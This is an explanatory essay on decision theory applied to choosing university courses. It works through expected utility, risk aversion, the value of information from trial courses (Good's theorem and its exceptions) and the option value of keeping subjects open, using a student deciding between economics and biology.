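# Choosing Courses Without Knowing What You Will Later Value: Risk, Information and Flexibility

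## The choice a student faces, and expected utility

Once or twice a year, most university students choose which subjects to study next. Economists and decision theorists treat this as a decision under uncertainty, because the student has to choose before she knows how well a subject will suit her. Their main tool is expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The theory applies to many kinds of choice, but education is a common example. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a biology degree that may lead to a lucrative job or to unemployment and debt.

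Suppose a student near the end of her first term at university has one free place in next term's timetable and has narrowed the choice to economics and biology. She studied economics for two years at school and has a fair idea of what more of it would be like, but she dropped biology at fifteen.

She does not know her ability in biology (how well she would do in it at university), her taste for it (how much she would enjoy it), or what it would be worth to her in later work, which depends on the job she ends up in and on what employers will then pay for. A student may be good at a subject that bores her, or may love and excel at one that few employers need. She will learn something about her taste from a few weeks of classes and something about her ability from the first exam, but she may learn what the subject is worth at work only years after graduating.

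Altonji, Blom and Meghir (2011), in *Heterogeneity in Human Capital Investments*, build a model of education and careers on these unknowns. Their students start with beliefs about their own ability and preferences, revise those beliefs as they try courses and jobs, and remain unsure about wages. Chance enters the learning too, since illness or a poor instructor can leave a capable student knowing less than she expected. Economists call the fit between a subject and a student's talents and tastes match quality, and some of them fold the two parts together. Altonji, Arcidiacono and Maurel (2015), in *The Analysis of Field Choice in College and Graduate School*, let ability stand for taste as well, to save notation. That does no harm in a calculation where only the total matters. A student deciding what to do about a poor first grade has more reason to keep them apart, because extra practice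 may mend weak preparation and will probably do less for boredom. (Both treatments suppose that she already has a taste or distaste for biology and merely has to find it out, whereas a course can also create one.)

### Courses, majors and degrees

A course takes up one place in a student's timetable for a term. A major is the subject in which she takes a large block of her courses, and it appears on her diploma. The degree is the whole qualification. In the United States, general education requirements, the major and free electives each make up roughly a third of a degree (Paulson, Stange and Flaster, 2024, *Classifying Courses at Scale*). One biology course can therefore serve as a requirement, an elective or the first step of a major, and the student need not say which when she enrols. Students in many other countries have less freedom, because universities admit them to a particular major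 and they must apply again to change it.

A student can lose years to a disappointing major, but only one term's place in the timetable to a disappointing course. Altonji, Blom and Meghir estimate that in 2009 American men who had majored in electrical engineering earned about 75 per cent more per hour than men who had majored in general education, a gap nearly as large as the one between college and high school graduates. Part of the difference between the majors reflects the kind of student who picks each subject, so it is not an estimate of what a given student would gain by switching.

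Most of the empirical evidence concerns majors because data on courses are harder to get and compare. Each college numbers and titles its courses in its own way, so researchers with transcripts from many colleges cannot easily tell which courses match. Paulson and colleagues had to train language-processing software to sort them. Some surveys that record majors include no transcripts at all. Light and Schreiner (2019) used credits by field to separate the effect of the major as a credential from the effect of the skills graduates gained in their courses, which data on majors alone would not have allowed.

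Courses and majors are still closely linked. *Forecasting Undergraduate Majors Using Academic Transcript Data*, a study of 26,892 undergraduates at one private university, found that a student's first course predicted their eventual major thirty times better than random guessing, and over a third better than always guessing the most common major. But a student who already plans to major in biology will tend to take biology first, so the forecast alone doesn't show that the first course influences the choice of major. Findings about majors apply only indirectly to choosing next term's courses.

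### Expected utility

To compare two subjects the student needs a list of the ways each could turn out, a probability for each of these outcomes, and a number for how good each would be. The expected utility of choosing a subject A is then

EU(A) = P(outcome 1 if A) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2 if A) × U(outcome 2) + …

and so on through all the outcomes. She should choose the subject with the highest total.

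Decision theorists often interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief. If she gives biology a 0.4 chance of suiting her, she is as confident of that as she would be of drawing a red ball from a bag where four of the ten balls are red. In most modern treatments, utility measures preference, and it covers anything she cares about, including interest, pay, friends in the class and time for sport. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, so she can add 10 to every figure or double them all and the ranking of subjects will stay the same. She also cannot compare her 60 with her room-mate's 60.

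There is a case for going by a weighted average even in a choice made only once. The argument from gambling is that average winnings over many repetitions almost certainly come close to the expected value. This fits choosing a degree less well than it fits roulette, because people choose a career at most a handful of times, and under different conditions each time. A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on repetition, is the 1944 theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, and her rankings do not run in circles. Suppose also that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two would be exactly as good to her. Finally, suppose that mixing the same chance of some further outcome into two gambles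 never reverses her ranking of them. Then outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts these conditions as reasonable has therefore accepted expected utility for single choices too.

Expected utility theory is a standard for choosing well. It often fails to predict what people do, but they might still do better to follow it.

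### Economics or biology, for good

Suppose the university requires the student to stay with whichever subject she enrols in next term until the end of her degree. She scores each outcome between 0 and 100. Economics is worth 60, and she is certain of it. Biology is worth 90 if it suits her, which she thinks has a probability of 0.4, and 30 if it does not, which has a probability of 0.6.

| | Biology suits her (0.4) | Biology does not suit her (0.6) | Average |
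|---|---|---|---|
| Take economics | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Take biology | 90 | 30 | 54 |

Biology averages 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 36 + 18 = 54, which is 6 points less than economics, so she takes economics. That choice may turn out wrong, since there is a 0.4 chance that biology would have been worth 30 points more to her. Altonji, Blom and Meghir distinguish between the expected and actual return to an education choice, and she can use only the expected return when she chooses.

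Treating the outcome of economics as certain is a simplification. A student who goes purely by the average score would make the same choice if economics had good and bad outcomes that averaged 60.

### Disliking risk

Choosing by average score gives a gain of 30 points the same weight as a loss of 30. Many people do not weigh them equally when the stakes are large. Risk aversion is preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, so a risk-averse student would turn biology down even if it averaged 60.

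The usual way to represent this is to let utility rise with the score, but by less with each extra point. Daniel Bernoulli made this argument about money in 1738. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing is worth 10,000 on average. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 for it, but a pauper would be foolish to, because the ducats he might lose matter more to him than those he might win. The square root is a convenient curve of this shape. The square roots of 30, 60 and 90 are about 5.48, 7.75 and 9.49, so going from 30 to 60 adds 2.27 to utility, while going from 60 to 90 adds only 1.74.

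With square-root utility, the irrevocable choice of biology has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9.49 + 0.6 × 5.48, or about 7.08. A certain score of about 50 has the same utility, since 7.08 squared is roughly 50. The risk therefore makes biology worth about 4 points less to this student than its average score, which is already 6 points below the score for economics. Here a student would choose economics whether she went by the average score or by expected utility. If economics were worth 52, a student who goes by the average would choose biology, while the student with square-root utility would still choose economics.

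There is some evidence that the kind of caution Bernoulli described affects real choices. *College Majors*, a research review by Patnaik, Wiswall and Zafar (2020), describes work by the economists Saks and Shore, who classified majors by the riskiness of later earnings. They classed education, health and engineering as safe and business as risky, and found that wealthier students tended to choose the risky majors, as Bernoulli's theory would predict. This is weak support, though, because children of wealthy families may have other reasons to study business, such as a family firm.

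The curve of a utility function cannot capture every kind of caution. The economist Maurice Allais demonstrated this in the 1950s with a pair of choices. In one version, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400 and a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500, and many now choose the larger prize. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing. No utility function, however it curves, yields both preferences. Theorists still disagree about whether people who have them are making a mistake. If our student values the certainty of economics in itself, beyond wanting to avoid a poor match with biology, the square-root utility function understates her reluctance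 to choose biology.

### Where the numbers come from

Few students could name figures like 60 and 90 on request, but they can calculate them from smaller judgments. Galotti, Ciner and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-making Styles in a Real-Life Decision*, gave 133 first-year students at Carleton College in Minnesota a worksheet about the majors they were considering. The students listed their criteria, weighted each from 1 to 10 by importance, and scored every major from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Our student could do the same for each subject, then multiply each score by its weight and add the results. An uncertain subject needs two columns of scores, one for each way it might turn out.

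| Criterion (weight) | Economics | Biology, if it suits her | Biology, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the work (5) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Use in later work (3) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Grades (2) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Weighted total | 60 | 90 | 30 |

The heavy weight on enjoyment is realistic. *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap* found that enjoying the coursework and gaining parents' approval mattered most to second-year students at Northwestern University in choosing a major.

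Small changes in the scores can change which subject comes out ahead. If she had scored her enjoyment of biology at 4 instead of 2 in the case where it doesn't suit her, that column would total 40, biology would average 60, and the two subjects would tie. Students' criteria can also change. *Real-Life decision making in college students I* (2014) followed first-year students for 14 months through seven decisions, three of them about the coming term's courses. When students faced the same decision again, only about half of their options or criteria recurred.

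A second method does not use criteria. The student imagines a lottery between the best outcome (biology that suits her) and the worst (biology that does not), and decides what chance of the best would make the lottery exactly as attractive as economics. If her answer is one half, economics lies halfway between 30 and 90, at 60. The square-root student would want a chance of about 0.57, which puts economics at 64. Her answer already includes her dislike of risk, so taking square roots afterwards would count it twice.

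The probability is harder to estimate. Statistics help a little. Altonji, Arcidiacono and Maurel report that 48 per cent of American students who start in science, technology, engineering and mathematics majors leave them, half for another major and half by dropping out. But our student still has to judge whether that figure applies to her, because the students it describes had chosen science to begin with, and some left for reasons unrelated to fit. Her own guess may be no better, since students tend to overestimate how well they will do.

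She does not need an exact probability. Biology and economics tie when 90p + 30(1 − p) = 60, which gives p = 0.5, so her estimate would have to rise from 0.4 to above 0.5 before her choice changed. This is the same one half that she gave as her answer about the lottery. She can also skip the scores and ask what chance of a good match would make biology just worth it, then whether she believes the chance is that high. The student with square-root utility would need a chance of about 0.57.

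She may not have a single probability in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory. It also lists goods that people cannot measure against each other, and she may find that enjoyment and pay are such goods. If she believes the chance lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, she can still choose, because economics has the higher expected utility throughout that range. If her range runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the choice stays open, and more arithmetic on the same beliefs will not settle it.

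## What a trial course is worth: the value of information

If the student's beliefs don't settle her choice, more calculation won't either, but new evidence might. Suppose the university relaxes its rule and lets her take one introductory biology course before she commits to a subject. Decision theorists measure how useful such a course is by its value of information, which is how much better she expects her choice to be with the evidence than without it, before subtracting what she gives up to get it.

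### If she could know for certain

Suppose first that the trial course would show for certain whether biology suits her, and that her scores are the same as before. If biology suits her, which has a probability of 0.4, she will take it and score 90. If not, she would score only 30 in biology, so she will take economics and score 60. Her expected score before the trial is therefore 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72. Without the trial she would take economics and score 60, so the information is worth 12 points.

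Those 12 points are the value of perfect information, the most she should give up for any evidence about her fit with biology. All of the gain comes from the four cases in ten where biology suits her. In the other six, she learns that economics is the right choice, which she would have made anyway.

The value also depends on how unsure she was at the start. If she gives biology a chance p of suiting her, knowing for sure whether it does is worth 30p points when p is below one half and 30(1 − p) points when p is above it. The value is highest, at 15 points, when p is one half and the two subjects tie. When p is 0.1, it is only 3 points.

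### A course that can mislead her

A real course gives her only an imperfect signal. A gifted lecturer can make biology fun for a student who will hate the next three years, and a bad term can put off someone who would have thrived. Suppose the trial gives the right signal 80 per cent of the time. If biology suits her, she has a 0.8 chance of a good experience, and if it does not, she still has a 0.2 chance of one.

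Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to follow by imagining 100 students exactly like her.

| | Biology suits her | Biology does not suit her | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good experience | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Poor experience | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 44 who have a good experience, 32 are suited to biology, so a good experience should raise her estimate from 0.4 to 32/44, or about 0.73. Biology is then worth 0.73 × 90 + 0.27 × 30, or about 73.6, and she takes it. A poor experience should lower her estimate to 8/56, or about 0.14. Biology is then worth about 38.6, and she takes economics. Before the trial she expects 0.44 × 73.6 + 0.56 × 60 = 66, compared with 60 from taking economics without a trial. The trial is therefore worth 6 points, half of what certainty would be worth.

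Counting the students who change course gives the same 6 points. Of the 100 students, 32 switch to biology and gain 30 points each, 12 switch and lose 30 each, and the other 56 take economics, as they would have without the trial. For a trial with reliability r, the average gain is 12r − 18(1 − r), or 30r − 18, so each extra percentage point of reliability adds 0.3 points.

A trial that is 60 per cent reliable is worth nothing to her. Of the 40 suited students, 24 have a good experience, and so do 24 of the 60 unsuited ones. A good experience therefore raises her estimate only to one half, which brings biology's expected score to exactly 60, level with economics. A poor experience leaves economics further ahead. Either way, what she learns about herself cannot improve her choice. With these scores, a student who initially leans towards economics needs a trial that is right more often than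 1 − p. If she put her chance of being suited to biology at 0.1, the trial would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Any trial better than a coin toss would be useful to a student who was evenly torn.

Because most students like her are unsuited to biology, a trial that encourages the unsuited also does more damage than one that discourages the suited. A showcase course that delights everyone suited to biology and 70 per cent of everyone else is worth nothing to her, since of every 100 students like her, 40 suited and 42 unsuited ones would have a good experience. A demanding course that pleases 70 per cent of the suited students but just 10 per cent of the unsuited is worth 6.6 points, more than the trial that is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups.

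Risk aversion lowers the trial's value somewhat. For the student with square-root utility, the 80 per cent trial is as good as a guaranteed score of about 64.5, so it gains her about 4.5 points instead of 6. A trial would have to be about 66 per cent reliable before it could change her mind.

### Good's theorem

None of these trials had negative value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true of free evidence in any choice. He was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier: why should anyone prefer a probability based on more evidence, when each probability is correct relative to its own evidence? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which in outline runs as follows, where A is an option, H a hypothesis (biology suits her, or it does not) and E a possible result of looking.

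1. If she chooses now, she works out Σ P(H) × U(A, H) for each option, summing over the hypotheses, and takes the option with the highest total.
2. If she looks first and sees E, she does the same with her revised probabilities, P(H given E).
3. She does not yet know which E she will see, so she weights the best total for each E by P(E). Since P(E) × P(H given E) is just P(H and E), the value of looking first is the sum, over all the results, of the highest f(A, E), where f(A, E) = Σ P(H and E) × U(A, H).
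4. The value of choosing now uses the same quantities in a different order. She adds up f(A, E) over all the results for each option, and only then takes the highest.
5. Let A* be the option she would choose now. For each result, the best option for that result scores at least as high as A*. Adding up over the results, looking first is worth at least as much as choosing A* now.

For the 80 per cent trial the numbers are these.

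| f(A, E) | Good experience | Poor experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 26.4 | 33.6 | 60 |
| Biology | 32.4 | 21.6 | 54 |
| Better of the two | 32.4 | 33.6 | 66 |

If she chooses now, she must pick a whole row, and the best row totals 60. Taking the trial first lets her pick the better cell in each column. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) compares the average of the maximums (looking first) with the maximum average (choosing now). The two are equal only when one option is best, or tied for best, whatever the trial shows. Economics is such an option when the trial is right only 60 per cent of the time.

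The statistician L. J. Savage, who proved a version of the theorem in 1954, gave a simpler argument. Anyone who makes an observation can still do whatever she would have done without it, because "the person is free to ignore the observation".

Two writers had the idea before either of them. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in a two-page note published decades after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey plotted how well a person expects to do against her probability for some uncertain fact, supposing that she always acts for the best. The student's curve is flat at 60 until p reaches one half, because she takes economics, and then climbs to 90 at p = 1. The trial moves her from 0.4 to either 0.73 or 0.14, which average 0.4 when weighted by their probabilities. With the same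 weights, the heights of the curve at those two points average 66, while its height at 0.4 is 60. Ramsey proved that if a person can adjust her action by degrees, her curve bends upward everywhere, so any relevant evidence brings a gain. The student has only two options, so her curve has a flat stretch, and evidence that leaves her on it gains her nothing.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published the first version in 1931. In her example, a card lies face down on a table, and the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and recalls that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the probability drops to 1/5. Both figures are correct given what the person knew at the time, but we prefer the better-informed one. Hosiasson explained this preference by arguing that a person who bets repeatedly can expect to win at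 least as much with the extra information as without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also credits her with a stronger result, that one source of evidence is worth at least as much as another if it settles everything the other does. A whole term of biology is therefore worth at least as much as its first three weeks, if both are free.

Good's theorem is about expected value, so she may still be unlucky. With the 80 per cent trial, she has a 0.12 chance of having a good experience in a subject that does not suit her, which would leave her 30 points worse off than without the trial.

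### Paying for the evidence

No university course is free in the required sense. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow take "free" to rule out any cost in money, time or opportunity, and a trial course has all three. It takes several hours a week and a place in the timetable that could have gone to more economics. So the theorem guarantees only that the trial's value before costs is never negative, and the student still has to subtract the costs. If she values the place at 4 points, the 80 per cent trial leaves her 2 points ahead, but if she values it at 7, she should skip the trial.

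The information from the course is worth at most 12 points, so if taking it would mean giving up more than that, she doesn't need to estimate its reliability. A student who needs a science course for her general education requirements may give up almost nothing by choosing biology, and in that case Good's theorem applies almost exactly.

### Misreading it

Savage's argument fails for a student who cannot ignore what she has seen. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof works only for someone who is certain that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes's rule. A person may revise them perfectly and still have good reason, from psychology or her own past, to doubt that she will.

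In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may favour either side. If she watches the first toss, she ought to become two-thirds confident that the second will match it. A bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth a third of a dollar to her, while a bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth minus $2. But Ann suspects that she might get carried away, become far too confident, and take the bigger bet. If the chance of that is more than one in seven, she does better not to watch, even though watching costs nothing. (Neth puts her inflated confidence at 0.9, where the two bets exactly tie, so it has to be a shade higher.)

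The student's case is similar. Suppose a single open lecture is right 55 per cent of the time. A good lecture, read properly, raises her estimate only to 0.45, so she should stay with economics. If she knows that a good lecture would make her switch to biology anyway, attending is worth 30 × 0.55 − 18, or −1.5 points. Since the lecture can't improve her choice even if she reads it properly, any chance that she would switch makes it a bad idea to attend.

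The 80 per cent trial is still worth taking even if she doubts herself much more. The risk is that she will talk herself into biology even after a poor experience. If she were certain to do so, the trial would be worth minus 6, because she would end up with biology's average of 54. If the chance of her doing so is w, the trial is worth 6 − 12w, which is positive when w is below one half.

Neth also proves two general results, assuming that a person's mistakes do not happen to track the truth. First, if she has any doubt about how she will revise her beliefs, free evidence is harmful in at least one possible choice, though not in all. Second, such doubt never makes evidence more valuable. How often students misread a course is a separate, empirical question.

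Ahmed and Salow suggest a principle that could help a student who distrusts her later judgment. Instead of "look before you leap", they advise making a choice depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. In their example, a bettor programs a computer to choose her bet according to a fact that she will never learn herself. The student can similarly write down a rule before the course starts, such as taking biology only if she gets at least a certain grade and keeps up with the reading without forcing herself. "Economics whatever happens" is one of the rules open to her, so the best rule can't be worse than choosing now, provided she sticks to it.

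The proof may also fail because her impressions are too blurred. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with 60 positions, on which a glance can place the hand only to within one position. Before looking, a person is offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is odd, and the same bet on even. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, so a person who knows this should not look. The proof fails here because the possible observations overlap (52 to 54, 53 to 55), whereas Good assumed that each one excludes the others.

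Good's result can hold even when what you learn is vague. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to people who learn something without becoming certain of it, although Ahmed and Salow consider such extensions too narrow in what they count as learning. A student's sense that she "quite liked" biology is vague, but it is hard to think of a course that would push every student towards the wrong answer as the clock does.

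### Imprecise beliefs and a taste for certainty

Good also assumed that she has a single probability for each hypothesis. Bradley and Steele show that if she has a range of probabilities instead, she may pay to avoid information. Suppose two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before she knows which urn it is, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once she knows, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because she doesn't know how many marbles in that urn are black. If she judges options by their worst case, she will now refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, she would pay any amount less than 1 not to learn which urn it is.

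A student would be in this position if she had heard that one of two biology lecturers is superb and the other hopeless, but not which, and a coin toss assigned her to one of them. Learning her lecturer's name would leave her less sure of what to expect.

Bradley and Steele blame part of the trouble on judging options by their worst case. They defend a more permissive rule, which rules out an option only if another option is better under every probability in the range. They prove that under this rule it is always acceptable to look at free evidence, though refusing it may be acceptable too.

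A student who can give only a range of probabilities often has a reason to take an ordinary trial course. The student who put biology's chances anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 was left with an open choice, but either result of the 80 per cent trial would settle it. After a good experience, her range becomes 0.63 to 0.86, and biology is the better choice throughout. After a poor one, it becomes 0.10 to 0.27, and economics is the better choice throughout.

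Good's theorem covers the students with square-root utility, because they still maximize expected utility. It doesn't cover people with the taste for certainty that Allais described. Ahmed and Salow consider telling such a person, before she chooses, whether her ticket is one of those that pay the same under both options. If it isn't, the two Allais choices become the same choice, and she will have to choose the same way in both. In one of them that goes against what she now prefers, so there she would rather not know. Someone who considers Allais's preferences reasonable has to accept that turning down free evidence can be reasonable too.

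### When looking changes the outcome

The proof also assumes that getting information doesn't change the value of the options. Skyrms illustrates this with a joke from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. If she finds out who the villain is before choosing, she will choose the biography, so she is right to avoid finding out.

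Trying a course can also change the options themselves. A poor biology grade may stay on her transcript and make an economics degree worth less to her, and a term away from economics may leave her rusty. Other effects are good, since the course will teach her some biology whether or not she continues, and may even create a taste for it.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common reply to cases like these, which is that they are not real exceptions because learning has a hidden downside in each. Once that downside is counted, the person faces an ordinary trade-off. Bradley and Steele give this reply for the crime novel, since reading it with the ending known is a different and worse experience, and so the information was never free. The reply seems right for the match, the novel and the transcript. If the student thinks the risk to her transcript makes the trial 2 points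 worse, she can subtract them from the 6.

Wheeler himself does not accept the reply as a general defence of Good's theorem. He gives an example much like the urns, in which the news is only the result of a coin toss. The news is free and changes no payoff, but a person who judges by the worst case would still turn it down. The reply does not fit Neth's Ann either, because watching the first toss does not change any of her bets. She loses because of a bad decision later, so a rule fixed in advance could help her.

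Wheeler also recalls that knowledge can harm a person in a way that arises only when other people respond to what she knows. In a game by the economist Martin Osborne, two equally ignorant players each receive a payoff of 2. If one learns the true state and the other knows she has learned it, the informed player gets at most 1.5, because her opponent now plays differently. A student might be harmed in a similar way if a scholarship committee took biology on her record as a sign that she was not committed to economics.

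### Cheaper evidence

Taking a course for a term is a slow way to find out about a subject. Someone weighing up the alternatives can ask a question from *When To Find More Information*, a short guide on the Effective Altruism Forum: if you knew more, would you change your decision? Evidence that could not change the decision is no use in making it, however interesting. The guide's discussion compares a summer internship in finance, which would show a person for certain whether she enjoys the work, with a 15-minute talk with someone in the field, which might move her from 50 per cent confidence that she would enjoy it to either 90 or 10. That looks optimistic, since a stranger can describe the work but knows little about her tastes. A much less reliable talk could still be worth 15 minutes.

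The table below applies the formula 30r − 18 to five sources. The reliabilities and costs are illustrative guesses, and the student should replace them with her own.

| Source | What she can learn from it | Reliability | Worth before cost | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabus | Topics, workload, how much mathematics | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| One lecture | Whether the material holds her attention | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
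| Talking to older students | What the later years are like | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Online course | How she copes with the exercises | 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trial course | All of these, plus laboratory work and a grade | 0.80 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The most informative source need not be the best choice. On these guesses, a conversation is worth only a quarter as much as a whole term before costs, but more after them. She won't learn much from any of the five sources about what biology will be worth to her at work.

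Pieces of evidence that are useless separately can be useful together. Neither the syllabus nor the lecture alone could change her choice, but if both are encouraging, her estimate rises to 0.55 and biology has the higher expected value, at 63. There is a 0.24 chance of this, so the pair is worth about 0.7 points, more than the 0.3 points she loses by getting them. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. The opinions of two older students who had the same bad lecturer are not independent, so together they are worth little more than one.

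It also helps to gather the easily obtained evidence first, because it can show whether the more demanding kind is worth getting. Suppose she talks to older students before deciding on the trial course. There is a 0.47 chance that they will encourage her, which would raise her estimate to about 0.55. The trial would then be worth 7.4 points to her, more than the 5 she gives up by taking it, because she would be almost evenly torn. If they discourage her, her estimate drops to about 0.26, the trial is worth only 1.9 points, and she should go straight to economics. This plan gains her about 2.3 points after subtracting what she gives up for the conversation and the trial, compared with 1.2 for the conversation alone and 1 for enrolling in the trial straight away.

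## What keeping options open is worth

Evidence about a subject helps a student only if she can still take the subject when she gets the evidence. A department may close a subject to her long before then, often by setting a prerequisite, a course she must pass before enrolling in later ones. Economists call the set of subjects still open to her at a later date her menu. Keeping a longer menu usually means giving something up, so she needs some idea of what the longer menu is worth.

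### The value of a menu

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. For example, a diner who books a restaurant months ahead may not know whether she will want steak or salad on the night. She may well prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only steak or only salad, although she will eat just one dish.

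To value a menu M, a student lists the tastes she might turn out to have. For each taste she finds the best item on the menu, and she then averages these best items, weighting each by the probability of the taste:

V(M) = Σ P(s) × max U(b, s)

Here U(b, s) is how good item b would be for her if she had taste s. The maximum runs over the items on the menu and the sum over the possible tastes. She takes the maximum before the average because she will know her taste by the time she picks. (Kreps's own formula has no separate probabilities, since doubling the utilities under one taste has the same effect as doubling its probability. The version above follows Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*.)

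Suppose our student's room-mate thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she will want to major in history, 0.2 in economics and 0.1 in physics. Her favourite will be worth 90 to her and each of the others 50. History has no prerequisite, but economics and physics require calculus, which she would have to take this year.

| What she turns out to want | Probability | Best subject without calculus | Best subject with calculus |
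|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.7 | 90 | 90 |
| Economics | 0.2 | 50 | 90 |
| Physics | 0.1 | 50 | 90 |
| Average | | 78 | 90 |

She has a 0.3 chance of needing calculus and would then gain 40 points from having taken it, so calculus adds 12 points to the value of her menu. She should take it if she values the time, effort and other courses she would give up at less than 12 points. If the chance is really 0.1, calculus adds only 4 points.

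Calculus also works as insurance. If she takes it, she is sure of 90, minus whatever she gives up to take the course. If she doesn't, she faces a gamble between 90 and 50. With the square-root utility from the earlier examples, that gamble is as good to her as a certain 76.8, so she would give up about 13 points for calculus instead of 12.

Kreps's theorem does for menus what von Neumann and Morgenstern's does for gambles. Suppose a person can rank all menus from best to worst, allowing ties, and adding an item never makes a menu worse for her. Suppose also that if adding physics to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding it to any longer version of that menu is worth nothing either. Kreps proved that such a person chooses between menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by the best item on it under each taste, even if she has no such list in mind.

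The theorem also lets an observer infer that a student is unsure which subject she will want if she would give something up to keep both open rather than commit to either one. If the room-mate were certain that she would want history, a menu of history and economics would be worth the same to her as history alone.

### The freedom to leave

A menu also includes the courses a student can switch to after she has started. The first student chose economics, worth 60 for certain, over biology, which averaged 54, assuming she could never change. Suppose instead that after a first year in biology she knows for certain whether it suits her and can switch to economics. She loses c points by switching, which account for the lost time and credits, any extra fees, and the biology she will no longer use.

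If biology suits her she stays and scores 90. If it does not, she leaves and scores 60 − c. Starting in biology is therefore worth

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × (60 − c) = 72 − 0.6c

which beats economics when c is below 20. At c = 10 it is worth 66. With a free exit it would be worth 72, the same as when perfect information about biology cost her nothing. If c were above 30 she would do better to stay in biology even though it did not suit her, and the freedom to leave would be worth nothing.

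At c = 10 she faces a 0.4 chance of 90 and a 0.6 chance of 50. The student with square-root utility values this gamble the same as a certain 64.6, so she also prefers to start in biology, and would for any switching cost up to about 16.6.

These figures depend heavily on how much the student learns in the first year. If the first year gives the right signal only 80 per cent of the time, as the trial course does, starting in biology at c = 10 is worth 60.4, only slightly more than economics. The student with square-root utility would then choose economics.

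Being able to leave makes riskier subjects more attractive. The table compares three versions of biology. Each has a 0.4 chance of suiting her and averages 54 if she cannot leave.

| Worth if it suits her | Worth if it does not | Average if she must stay | Average if she can leave at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40 | 54 | 60 |
| 90 | 30 | 54 | 66 |
| 99 | 24 | 54 | 69.6 |

When she can leave, the bad outcome is 50 in every row, because she would rather move to economics than stay in biology for 40, 30 or 24. The rows then differ only in how good biology is when it suits her, so even a very cautious student should prefer the last row, which would be the riskiest if she couldn't leave.

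Similar reasoning helps her decide which of several unfamiliar subjects to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem for a person who can pay to learn what each alternative is worth, one at a time, and then take the best one found. *Gittins Index Excerpt* (Heckman, 2021), a set of lecture slides, presents the alternatives as occupations or college majors. Weitzman's solution gives each alternative a reservation price, which is the guaranteed value that would leave a person indifferent between accepting it and paying to look at the alternative while keeping that value as a fallback. She should look first at the alternative with the highest reservation price.

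Suppose trying any subject takes 4 points off the student's score, and psychology is equally likely to be worth 70 or 50. If she already has a sure score of z, trying biology gains her 0.4 × (90 − z) on average before the deduction, which equals 4 when z is 80. Trying psychology gains her 0.5 × (70 − z), which equals 4 when z is 62. Biology's break-even score is higher, so she should try it first, although psychology has the higher average and the smaller risk. This assumes that she can still take psychology after trying biology, which a strict sequence of prerequisites might prevent.

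### Where the idea came from

Weisbrod (1962), in *Education and Investment in Human Capital*, gave one of the earliest economic accounts of option value. He argued that economists had understated the return to a high school education because it gives a pupil both a better-paid job and the chance to go on to college. He valued this chance by multiplying the probability that a pupil will go on to college by the return from doing so in excess of the 5 per cent he assumed the money could earn elsewhere.

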